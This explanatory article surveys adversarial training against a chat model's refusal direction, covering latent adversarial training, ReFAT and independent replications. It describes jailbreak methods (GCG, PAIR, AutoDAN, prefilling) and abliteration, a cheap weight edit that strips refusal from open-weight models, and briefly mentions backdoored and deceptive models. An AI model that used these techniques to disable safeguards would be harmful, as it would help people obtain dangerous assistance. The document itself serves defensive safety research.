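# Adversarial training that targets a language model's known safety directions

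## What a guided adversary is and how it differs from gradient search

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models robust. During training, a second process, called the adversary, searches for changes to the model's input or internal state that make it fail, and the model learns to behave correctly despite them. Developers of large language models use the method mostly for safety. They train chat models to refuse requests for help with, say, stealing an identity or writing a virus, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. Developers can collect jailbreaks and train on them, but nobody can search all possible prompts, and a model that resists one family of jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to another.

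Since 2024, several research groups have tried *guided* adversaries, which base their perturbations on a mechanism already identified in the model. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of trained models, had found that refusal in many chat models depends heavily on one direction in their internal activations. A developer can delete that direction during training and require the model to refuse anyway. An *unguided* adversary searches for any damaging perturbation or prompt, usually by following gradients, without relying on a theory of how refusal works.

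### The training problem

One formula covers both kinds. Take a harmful request x, and let Hₓ stand for the model's internal activations on it. Let z be a safety score that rises as a refusal becomes more likely relative to a compliant answer. The adversary picks the perturbation δ that makes z as small as possible, and training adjusts the model's weights θ to make that worst case as good as possible:

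max over θ of the average over x of [ min over δ in T(x) of z(Hₓ + δ) ]

*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) writes the problem this way and describes z as a log-likelihood ratio, log p(refusal) − log p(compliance). The printed formula divides one logarithm by the other, which would give a safer model a lower score, so the difference is presumably intended. Other papers write the same problem as a min-max over a loss, with the signs reversed.

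The methods differ mainly in T(x), the set of perturbations the adversary can use. If T(x) contains rewordings of the prompt, the result is ordinary adversarial training on jailbreaks, which takes a lot of compute because finding each jailbreak requires a long search. If T(x) is a ball of small vectors that the adversary can add to the activations, the search takes less compute. If T(x) contains a single perturbation, computed in advance from a known mechanism, there is nothing to search, so the inner minimum disappears.

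### Latent adversarial training

These activations are in the residual stream. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector. Each layer adds two things to that vector: first the output of an attention step, which draws on earlier tokens, and then the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one token at a time. In symbols, x̃ = x + Attn(x), and the next layer receives x̃ + MLP(x̃). The residual stream is this running total. Because layers only add to it, whatever one layer writes stays available to later ones unless something cancels it. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small Meta model that *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) examines, each token's vector has 3,072 numbers.

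Latent adversarial training (LAT) lets the adversary change the residual stream directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, cut the model in two: f turns the input xᵢ into activations, and g turns activations into an output. With yᵢ as the desired output and L as the loss, they solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) ]

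Ordinary adversarial training differs only in where it adds δ, computing g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)). Both versions find δ by projected gradient descent. The algorithm computes how the loss changes with each entry of δ, moves δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back to length ε whenever it exceeds that limit. After some number of steps, training holds δ fixed and updates the weights to lower the loss. Without the limit ε, the adversary could overwrite the activations with whatever state produces the harmful answer, and no choice of weights upstream would help. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range that occurred in the current batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions.

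Casper and colleagues use the latent attack to stand in for failures that nobody has found yet, not because they expect an attacker to have access to the activations. A model's layers cannot in general produce every possible activation vector, so some of the states that the adversary creates correspond to no real input. They count this as an advantage, because the adversary can set off a failure without finding the input that triggers it. It presumably also wastes some of the training on defending against states that never arise.

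The results varied a lot by task. On an image classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, LAT improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, measured as area under the curve, by 68% more than input-level adversarial training did. On a text classifier, the advantage was 1.1%. In some configurations, both methods made a language model with an implanted backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour) more responsive to the trigger.

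Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a goal. In the earlier version it pushed the model away from the right answer, in any direction. In theirs, called targeted LAT, it pushes towards a particular harmful completion r and away from a refusal c, by minimising

−log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ))

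The model then trains on the same expression with r and c swapped, plus a term on harmless conversations to preserve its ordinary abilities. The adversary perturbs only the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate size limit at each layer. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate fell from 48.8% to 6.8% for an attack that writes the start of the model's answer, and from 19.7% to 0.9% for a gradient-optimised prompt attack. Refusal training without an adversary lowered these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%. The final model had also trained against perturbations of its token embeddings, so the remaining improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the latent adversary.

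The whole procedure needed about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. R2D2, a defence that trains on a constantly refreshed pool of optimised jailbreak prompts, needed 6,558 times as much in the same group's experiments on Llama 2.

When Sheshadri and colleagues went back to an adversary without a target, protection against those two attacks got much worse, so specifying the bad output evidently helps. But both versions of LAT are unguided, because even the targeted adversary is given only the words to elicit from the model, with no information about how the model comes to produce them.

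The idea of an adversary that doesn't have to produce a real input predates both papers. Evan Hubinger developed it in 2019 in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, starting from a proposal by Paul Christiano. The aim was to deal with a model that behaves well throughout training but would behave unacceptably on some input. Christiano's example was a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. An adversary limited to real inputs would have to factor the number first. A relaxed adversary only has to describe the input, for instance as "an input that contains the factors", and an overseer then judges how likely the model is to misbehave on it. Christiano called such descriptions pseudo-inputs. Hubinger concluded that the scheme depends above all on transparency, because the overseer has to work out what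 the model would do on an input that it cannot run. Perturbing activations is one practical version of the relaxation. A guided adversary is closer to what Hubinger described because it uses knowledge of the model's internals.

### The refusal direction

In most work since 2024, that knowledge is a single vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for it in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, on the template tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the mean activation over the harmless prompts from the mean over the harmful prompts, a technique called difference in means. This gives one candidate vector r for each combination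 of layer and position, and dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂.

A difference in means exists between any two sets of prompts, though, and the model may not use it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* points out that a direction can separate harmful from harmless requests without affecting the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore tested each candidate direction with two interventions on fresh prompts. In the removal test, they deleted the component along r̂ at every layer and token and checked whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests. In the addition test, they added r to the activations at the layer where r was computed and checked whether the model began to refuse harmless requests. A direction that passes the first test is necessary for refusal, and one that passes the second is sufficient to produce it.

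Removing the direction also had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) below 0.1. The direction could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where removing it might only stop the model from writing the "I" in "I cannot". Of the remaining directions, they chose the one whose removal reduced refusal most. For Llama 3 8B, this was a vector from layer 12 of 32.

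Adding the direction made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. After the direction was removed, models that had refused nearly all of a list of 100 harmful requests complied with most of them. Arditi and colleagues also showed how to make the removal permanent by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so that the model can no longer write along r̂. This edit cost less than five dollars of computation for a 70-billion-parameter model. It is the basis of abliteration, which hobbyists now routinely apply to models with downloadable weights.

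*DeepRefusal*, the defence in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), still picks its direction by the same two tests, as does *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). It is less clear how much of refusal the direction accounts for. Arditi and colleagues warned that it might just as easily represent "harm" or "danger" as refusal, and that their way of extracting it was probably not the best. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction does not fully account for refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases of open models. After direction-based removal, the newer release kept anywhere from 1 percentage point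 less refusal than its predecessor to 37 points more, depending on the pair and the method.

The direction is attractive as a training adversary because jailbreaks appear to suppress it. Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix reduced the activations' alignment with r̂ to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them weakened the direction's activation, by up to 83%. If very different prompts succeed by suppressing the same component, then deleting that component imitates them all at once, with very little computation.

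### Three operations that papers call removal

"Removing the refusal direction" can mean at least three things, and the differences matter for training. Here, h is the activation vector of one token.

Plain ablation replaces h with h − r̂r̂ᵀh. The product r̂ᵀh is a number, the length of h's component along r̂, and multiplying it by r̂ gives the vector to subtract. Suppose activations had only two entries, with h = (3, 1) and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂ᵀh = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r̂.

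Yu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B even harmless prompts have components far from zero along the refusal direction. Setting the component to zero in that model may therefore fail to stop refusal, and it can push the activations outside their normal range. To avoid this, they add back the harmless average, replacing h with h − r̂r̂ᵀh + r̄, where r̄ is the mean of r̂r̂ᵀh over harmless prompts. If the average component is 0.5 in the example, r̄ is (0.3, 0.4) and the result is (1.74, −0.68). In Gemma 2B the harmless average is much closer to zero, which may be why Arditi and colleagues reported no such problem.

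The third operation subtracts the same vector r from every h, giving h − r. Adding r instead gives the addition test, and replacing r with an adjustable multiple of r̂ gives steering. If harmful prompts average 2.5 along r̂ and harmless ones average 0.5, the difference is 2, so r = 2 × r̂ = (1.2, 1.6).

| Operation | Formula | Result for h = (3, 1) | Component left along r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − r̂r̂ᵀh | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
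| Ablation with the harmless average put back | h − r̂r̂ᵀh + r̄ | (1.74, −0.68) | 0.5 |
| Subtraction of a fixed vector | h − r | (1.80, −0.60) | 0.6 |

For this request, the last two rows nearly agree. For a milder request whose component along r̂ is only 1, ablation still leaves 0 and the corrected version 0.5, but subtraction leaves −1, far past the harmless average. Both forms of ablation erase the differences between requests along r̂, while subtraction preserves them because it shifts every request by the same amount.

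In the example, ablation moves h by 2.6 units. A latent adversary with ε of at least 2.6 could have chosen the same move, so with a perfect search it would do at least as much damage at that layer. The case for guidance is therefore practical. Gradient search is never perfect and requires extra passes through the model at every training step, and the most damaging perturbation within the ball may be one that no prompt could cause. A guided perturbation takes little compute and, if the evidence on jailbreaks is correct, resembles what real attacks do.

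### Why refusal has to move

Training under ablation makes the task harder and also changes which parts of the model can learn from it. The matrix P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ performs the ablation, so the later layers receive Ph instead of h. If the loss has gradient g with respect to what those layers receive, then by the chain rule its gradient with respect to h is Pg (P is symmetric), which has no component along r̂. For example, with g = (1, 0) and the same r̂ as before, Pg is (0.64, −0.48), and its dot product with r̂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. A weight that writes only along r̂ therefore gets no gradient back through that point. Changing how strongly it writes along r̂ cannot lower the loss, so gradient descent has to find another route to a refusal.

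The other route might be a different direction at the same layer, or r̂ itself at a layer or token where the ablation does not apply. The model might also learn to refuse everything, which is why these methods mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. The new route may not be hard to attack. The model could move its refusal to a second direction just as fragile as the first, and an attacker who repeats the extraction on the finished model would find it. Coalson and Hong repeat the process, each time ablating every direction found so far, retraining, and looking for the next one.

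Adding the harmless average back doesn't change this, as long as training treats r̄ as a constant. Subtracting a fixed vector is different because the derivative of h − r with respect to h is the identity. The gradient along r̂ passes through unchanged, so the model can lower its loss by writing *more* strongly along r̂ until it outweighs the subtraction. Re-estimating r frequently partly prevents this, because the subtracted vector then grows with the gap between harmful and harmless activations. The difference matters for ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, because its published training step subtracts the vector instead of projecting it out.

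Latent adversarial training also adds a vector and lets the gradient through, so it doesn't inherently push the model to abandon any particular direction. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* that refusal was more concentrated after such training.

### Attacks and measures

The experiments test defended models with a fairly standard set of attacks. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) needs the model's weights because it uses gradients to search for a suffix to a harmful request that makes the model comply. AutoPrompt is an earlier gradient-based search for prompt tokens. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate jailbreak prompts and keeps those that make a harmful answer more likely. PAIR doesn't need the weights, since a second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and tries again. Human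 jailbreaks are fixed templates written and shared by people, often built around role-play. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. The guided attack removes the refusal direction, either by ablating it while the model runs or by abliterating the weights.

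An attack is adaptive if the attacker runs the whole search again on the defended model instead of replaying prompts that worked on the original. Likewise, a direction extracted from the original model may fail on the defended one, while a freshly extracted direction succeeds. Replayed attacks take less compute, but they tend to make the defence look stronger than it is.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfilled, according to a judge. It can vary enormously with the test conditions and with the judge, which is normally another language model. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit reached 22.6% on Llama 2 7B with the model's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Sheshadri and colleagues scored a many-shot attack on Llama 2 7B with two judges and got 20.8% from one and 94.9% from the other. After reading some of the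 answers, they also suspected that in some cases most of the successes counted by the stricter judge were false alarms. Counting stock refusal phrases takes less computation than using a judge, but Young found that the two methods differed by 7 percentage points per model on average. Comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are therefore more reliable than comparisons of raw figures between papers.

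A model can also get a low ASR by refusing everything. Papers therefore report over-refusal, often on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also report general ability on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and MT-Bench (graded conversation).

### Two open questions

Robustness to a guided adversary may not carry over to attacks that were absent from training, because ablation covers only one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Training against ablation should protect against GCG or PAIR to the extent that those attacks work by pushing activations along that direction, but there is no obvious reason for it to help against attacks that work some other way. Gradient search covers more directions, but it covers each less thoroughly and only within the perturbation bound ε.

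Computing a difference in means requires prompts that trigger the behaviour and prompts that do not. This is easy for refusal, because lists of harmful requests are publicly available. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, there are no triggering prompts to average and so no direction to remove, but a latent adversary can at least start searching from a description of the bad output. Partial knowledge of the mechanism may be riskier than none. If refusal depends on several directions and training removes only one, the model can pass every test built on that direction while the others remain as fragile as before.

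## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed: ReFAT

Refusal Feature Adversarial Training, or ReFAT, uses the ablation attack during training. Yu and colleagues at Meta, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, remove the refusal direction while a model reads a harmful request and train the model to refuse anyway. The method is based on the claim that very different jailbreaks, such as a string of optimised gibberish and a role-play script, prevent refusal by suppressing the same direction.

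### Do jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction?

The group took three chat models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for safety tests. They attacked each model with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks, kept the prompts that worked, and measured how far each attack had moved the residual stream. Let A(x) be the jailbroken version of request x, and h the activation at the last token of the user's turn. The average shift at a given layer is

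s = mean of h(A(x)) − mean of h(x)

They measured the cosine similarity between s and −r, where r is the difference in means between 500 requests from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, and 500 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

All four attacks pushed the activations towards the harmless side at every layer except the earliest. The similarities were well above those for a baseline direction, which Yu and colleagues computed by randomly splitting the same harmful and harmless prompts into two sets. In their plots, the attacks' similarities reach roughly 0.5 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Gemma.

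A cosine of 0.5 is high for vectors with thousands of entries, but it is well below 1. The squared cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, which is 25% at 0.5 and 64% at 0.8. In Llama and Mistral, then, about three quarters or more of the average shift, measured this way, lies in other directions. Some of that is probably innocuous, since a jailbroken prompt is longer and stranger than the original. The averages also cover only successful attacks, and without failed ones for comparison, we can't tell from the cosines whether this shift determines if an attack succeeds.

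A second experiment gets closer to cause and effect. The group gave each model the successful jailbreaks again, but reset the component along r̂ at each layer to its average over the original, undisguised harmful requests:

h′ = h − r̂r̂ᵀh + (average of r̂r̂ᵀh over the plain harmful requests)

Suppose plain harmful requests average 2.5 along r̂ and a jailbreak lowers one to 0.8. The reset restores it to 2.5 and changes nothing else about the jailbreak. The attacks' success rates fell steeply for all four attacks on all three models.

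The reset experiment is better evidence than the cosines. If an attack had left the component alone, the reset would have changed almost nothing and the attack would still have worked. So the attacks must have worked partly by lowering the component. The experiment does not rule out other effects, though. A jailbreak that needed both a weaker refusal signal and some second effect would also fail after the reset. In the original model, the second effect is harmless once the refusal signal is restored. But training under ablation moves refusal to a different route through the network, and the second effect could interfere with that route.

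To check that the reset had not simply broken the models, Yu and colleagues measured their general ability with the component held at the harmful level. Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.5 and its MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 7.07, and the other two models changed just as little. The MT-Bench result is odd because Arditi and colleagues had made models refuse harmless questions by adding the refusal direction, and a model that refused ordinary conversation should lose much more than 0.17 points. Perhaps setting the component to the average harmful level changes it less than their addition did, or perhaps the reset applied only to the last token of the prompt. Yu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

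Later measurements partly agree. Coalson and Hong also found that the jailbreaks they tried weakened the refusal direction. *HARC* (2026) tracks separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and reports three patterns instead of one. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known role-play prompt, suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact. PAIR makes harmfulness negative while activating refusal. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, suppresses both. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which some jailbreaks weakened refusal without reversing the model's judgement that the request was harmful.

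Yu and colleagues count PAIR among the attacks that suppress refusal. This looks like a contradiction but may not be one, because their r is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so it presumably mixes a signal for "this is harmful" with a signal for "refuse this". PAIR rewrites a request until it looks innocent, which would lower the harmfulness signal and produce a shift along −r even if the refusal signal rose. On this reading, all four attacks make a harmful request resemble a harmless one along r. That is still useful for training, but it is a weaker claim than the "universal mechanism" in the paper's abstract, and one vector may not adequately represent the different ways attacks create this resemblance.

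### Is ablation close to the worst case?

Adversarial training is supposed to use the most damaging perturbation available, which is usually found by gradient search. Yu and colleagues say that removing the refusal direction approximates this perturbation, which would make the search unnecessary.

Their test used HarmBench requests that the model refuses when asked directly. For each request, they ran the model 100 times, each time adding a different vector of length 1 to the residual stream across all layers. Ninety-nine of the vectors were random, and the other was the refusal direction from one layer. They ranked the 100 runs by the safety score z. A rank of 100 means that every random vector left the model at least as safe as the refusal direction did. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to 100. Those from other layers ranked lower, some apparently as low as 20, whereas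 a typical random vector would rank around 50.

However, random vectors are a very weak baseline. A small perturbation δ changes the safety score by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of z. The worst vector of length 1 points along −g and lowers the score by the full length of g. A random one has a component along g of about 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so that is 1/64, or 0.016. The most damaging of 99 random vectors reaches about 2.5 times that, or 0.04. A direction with a cosine of only 0.1 to the worst case would therefore lower the score more than all 99 nearly every time, but only a tenth as much as the worst case. The top rank shows that the refusal direction is special, but not that it is close to the worst direction.

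The paper does not make the natural comparison with a perturbation of the same length found by gradient descent, the kind a latent adversary uses.

Errors in the printed formulas make the result harder to interpret. For example, the safety score is printed as a ratio of two log-likelihoods instead of their difference. Suppose a safe model gives a refusal a log-likelihood of −2 and a compliant answer −10, and a successful attack swaps the two numbers. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 5 even though the model has become less safe, while the difference correctly falls from 8 to −8.

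The formula for the rank contains a second error: it adds r̂ where the argument requires subtracting it. Adding the refusal direction should make a model refuse more, and with the ratio as printed, more refusal means a lower z, which gives a rank near 100. Under the printed formula, the plot would therefore show that adding the refusal direction increases refusal more than adding random vectors does, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown something very close to that. Most likely the experiment used the difference and subtracted the direction, in which case the text describes the plot correctly. A high rank fits both versions because the two errors cancel.

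A later study by Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein, *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* (2026), offers some indirect support for the claim. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, by deleting several directions at once. One attack found the directions by difference in means, re-extracting after each deletion, and another optimised the whole set by gradient descent. With four directions deleted, the original model still refused 21.8% of harmful requests under the first attack and 31.2% under the second. Gradient search therefore did no better than averaging, at least with 200 steps and a penalty for disturbing harmless prompts. It also minimised the odds of a single opening token as a proxy for refusal, which may have been slightly the wrong target. Directions found by averaging look competitive with searched ones here, which is enough to make them worth training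 on.

### The training procedure

ReFAT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with one change. Its data consist of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, 5,000 harmless conversations paired with helpful answers, and 150 requests from XSTest, with answers written by Llama 3 8B. The loop works as follows:

1. Every 4 training steps, run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and compute a fresh difference in means at each layer.
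2. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless examples.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal direction from the activations of the harmful requests, over the last three quarters of the layers. Never touch the harmless ones.
4. Update the weights to make the refusals and the helpful answers more likely.

Write H for a request's activations at all layers, R for the set of difference vectors, and p for the probability of removal. The loss is

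L = − p · E[log P(refusal | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | x, H)] − E[log P(answer | x′, H)]

where x is a harmful request, x′ a harmless one, and E an average over the data. The last term is the utility loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything. When training is over, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The group updated the models with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small low-rank matrices added to them. They chose p and the range of layers using 40 AdvBench requests, because running GCG on the full test set for every setting would have taken too long. A probability of p = 0.5 gave the best balance between results on requests with and without an attack. Removing the direction from the last 75% or 50% of the layers gave the most stable training. Training for more than one pass through the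 data made the models more vulnerable, which the group attributed to overfitting.

ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training because the activations shift as the weights change, so a direction computed from the original model would gradually go out of date. This seems sensible, although *Beyond Surface Alignment* later got its best results with a single fixed direction.

It is unclear what "remove" means in step 3. The text describes removing or ablating the direction, but the loss above and the pseudocode in the appendix both use H − R, which subtracts the whole difference vector. The conference version of Yu and colleagues' paper adds that training leaves out the term that restores the harmless average, because computing it slowed training and improved little. That remark would make sense for a projection, h − r̂r̂ᵀh, but subtraction has no such term. On average it doesn't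 need one, because the mean harmful activation minus the difference in means is the mean harmless activation.

The ReFAT group reports that plain zeroing along the direction caused significant degradation in early small-scale experiments, so training with it would start from a degraded model. Subtraction avoids that problem but may introduce another, because the residual stream carries each layer's changes to the next and repeated subtractions add up. Suppose harmful requests average 2.5 along r̂ and harmless ones 0.5, at every layer. The first subtraction brings a typical harmful request to 0.5, the second to −1.5 and the third to −3.5. If the code changes the activations in place, the model trains against something far more extreme than the ablation attack that the paper tests. Projection doesn't accumulate this way, because removing a component that is already zero changes nothing. The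 two methods also produce different gradients. Anyone reproducing ReFAT has to pick one, and the results could well depend on the choice.

### Results on three models

The group tested on 400 requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. They compared ReFAT with the original models and with refusal training on the same data with p = 0, which isolates the effect of the ablation. They also compared it with R2D2, one LAT model, and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the token embeddings by gradient search. In the table, attack success rates are percentages, a dash marks a defence that the group did not test on that model, and the last row gives the number of forward and backward passes through the model per training step.

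| Model | Attack | Untrained | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 10.4 | 4.91 | 4.77 | 7.39 | 3.25 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | GCG | 27.1 | 28.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 9.06 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 29.9 | 29.1 | 19.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | AutoDAN | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Human-written | 7.13 | 7.22 | 6.27 | 7.98 | 6.27 | 5.54 |
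| Llama 3 8B | Ablation | 53.3 | 50.8 | 43.9 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 41.1 | 13.5 | 5.59 | 9.71 | – | 5.79 |
| Mistral 7B | GCG | 63.5 | 57.5 | 22.7 | 19.9 | – | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 69.7 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 45.7 | – | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | AutoDAN | 77.4 | 50.1 | 27.4 | 32.4 | – | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Human-written | 72.9 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 10.1 | – | 6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Ablation | 85.6 | 70.0 | 44.6 | 67.2 | – | 21.1 |
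| Gemma 7B | None | 28.7 | 5.10 | – | 4.35 | – | 5.17 |
| Gemma 7B | GCG | 61.4 | 54.7 | – | 14.9 | – | 11.6 |
| Gemma 7B | PAIR | 38.4 | 29.5 | – | 14.8 | – | 8.75 |
| Gemma 7B | AutoDAN | 13.0 | 11.8 | – | 9.10 | – | 6.54 |
| Gemma 7B | Human-written | 26.2 | 9.90 | – | 9.35 | – | 9.90 |
| Gemma 7B | Ablation | 92.8 | 44.2 | – | 64.4 | – | 18.8 |
| All | Passes per step | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2566 / 6 | 11 / 11 | 11 / 11 | 1.5 / 1 |

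ReFAT lowers the ablation attack's success rate on Llama from 53.3% to 10.4%. This is the least surprising result, because ReFAT trains against almost exactly that attack. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they extracted a new direction from each defended model or reused one from the original model. Reusing one would make the defence look more effective than it is.

GCG and PAIR are more informative tests because neither attack appears in training. On Llama, ReFAT cuts GCG's success rate from 27.1% to 13.3% and PAIR's from 29.9% to 11.5%. Refusal training on the same data barely changes either rate (28.3% and 29.1%), so the improvement comes from ablating the refusal direction. The same holds for GCG on the other two models. This is the best evidence that robustness to an adversary that targets the refusal direction carries over to attacks that search for a prompt.

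The other two jailbreaks are less informative on Llama 3 8B because they succeed less often than asking directly. On the untrained model, AutoDAN succeeds on 2.07% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 7.13%, compared with 10.4% for direct requests, so a defence has almost nothing to improve. Mistral is a better test. On that model, ReFAT reduces the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 72.9% to 6.5%, although refusal training alone achieves most of that reduction, bringing the rate to 15.3%.

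ReFAT also makes Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests when there is no attack. The ReFAT model complies with 7.60% of them, compared with 4.91% for the refusal-trained model. This may be because half of ReFAT's refusal training takes place under ablation, so the model gets less practice refusing without it. With Mistral, the ReFAT model complies less often than the refusal-trained model (5.79% against 13.5%), so this may not be a general weakness.

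The LAT column allows a comparison between ReFAT's guided adversary and an unguided one, though only on Llama. LAT does better than ReFAT against GCG, with an attack success rate of 9.06%, and worse against PAIR, at 20.7%. It barely helps against ablation, where the success rate is 45.0%, compared with 53.3% for the untrained model, although a latent adversary could in principle have found that perturbation by itself. The comparison is not quite fair, because the group downloaded a finished model from Sheshadri and colleagues instead of training one on their own data. But CAT, which they trained themselves, shows a similar gap on Llama, where it slightly beats ReFAT against GCG but leaves the ablation attack at 36.5%. So some robustness to ablation carries over to GCG, but much less carries over from GCG to ablation.

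General ability hardly changed. On Llama, MMLU went from 65.9 to 65.2 and MT-Bench from 7.24 to 6.98, slightly better than after refusal training. Over-refusal was low too. Llama answered 97.6% of the harmless XSTest questions after ReFAT, compared with 97.2% before. Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, but refusal training had the same effect. This was an easy test because the 100 test questions came from the same dataset as the 150 training examples. The three ReFAT models also refused 0, 2 and 6 of 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which called for a refusal.

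ReFAT also takes much less compute than competing methods because it needs no gradient search, only extra forward passes to compute the direction. Running 64 requests every 4 steps averages 16 per step, or half a batch of 32, which is why the table lists 1.5 forward passes. (Gemma was trained with batches of 8, so its overhead should be higher than the table shows.) The ReFAT paper reports 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that is the ratio of forward passes alone, 2,566 to 1.5. Including backward passes, the ratio is 2,572 to 2.5, or roughly 1,000. Compared with LAT and CAT, the reduction is about ninefold.

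The models' answers under ablation suggest that ReFAT teaches a model to refuse even after ablation has changed the tone of its first words. Asked how to steal someone's identity, the original Llama opens with "A sneaky question!" and then gives the steps. The ReFAT version opens just as cheerfully, with 'The old "don't do this" alert!', but declines in the next sentence. Without ablation, both models give the same stock refusal.

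### Tests by other groups

Two papers from November 2026 retrained ReFAT from scratch, and neither got results as good as the original.

Merchan and colleagues used projection instead of subtraction and updated all the weights of Llama 3.2 1B instead of using LoRA. They then counted how many directions an attacker must delete, re-extracting each time, before refusal of harmful requests falls reliably below 30%. The number was 4 for the untouched model and 9 after ReFAT, or 12 with three passes through the data. Against the gradient-optimised attack with eight directions, the ReFAT model refused 40.8% of harmful requests, compared with 16.0% for the untouched model. So the robustness extends beyond the single direction that training removes. It still offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because deleting a dozen directions takes almost no effort.

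The training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 7.8% to 23.8%. This over-refusal inflates the other numbers, because a model that refuses more of everything will refuse more harmful requests under attack. In a smaller controlled comparison with eight weight updates, ablation during training did not help against the deletion of one direction. After the attack, the model trained with ablation refused 87.8% of harmful requests, while a model with supervised training alone refused 98.0%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions reduced refusals of harmless requests to 1.6%, but MMLU fell from 45.9% to 42.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and Merchan and colleagues did not use the XSTest examples that Yu and colleagues included to prevent over-refusal.

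The second test is even less favourable to ReFAT. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with three training runs for each defence. The attacker always extracts the direction from the defended model and chooses the best layer for removing it. On Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary ablation gave a harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.734 with ReFAT and 0.801 without any defence, so ReFAT hardly helped against the attack it was built for. Under prefilling, ReFAT raised harm from 0.101 to 0.528. On a combined score for safety, answer quality and retained ability, ReFAT scored below the undefended model for five of the eight models.

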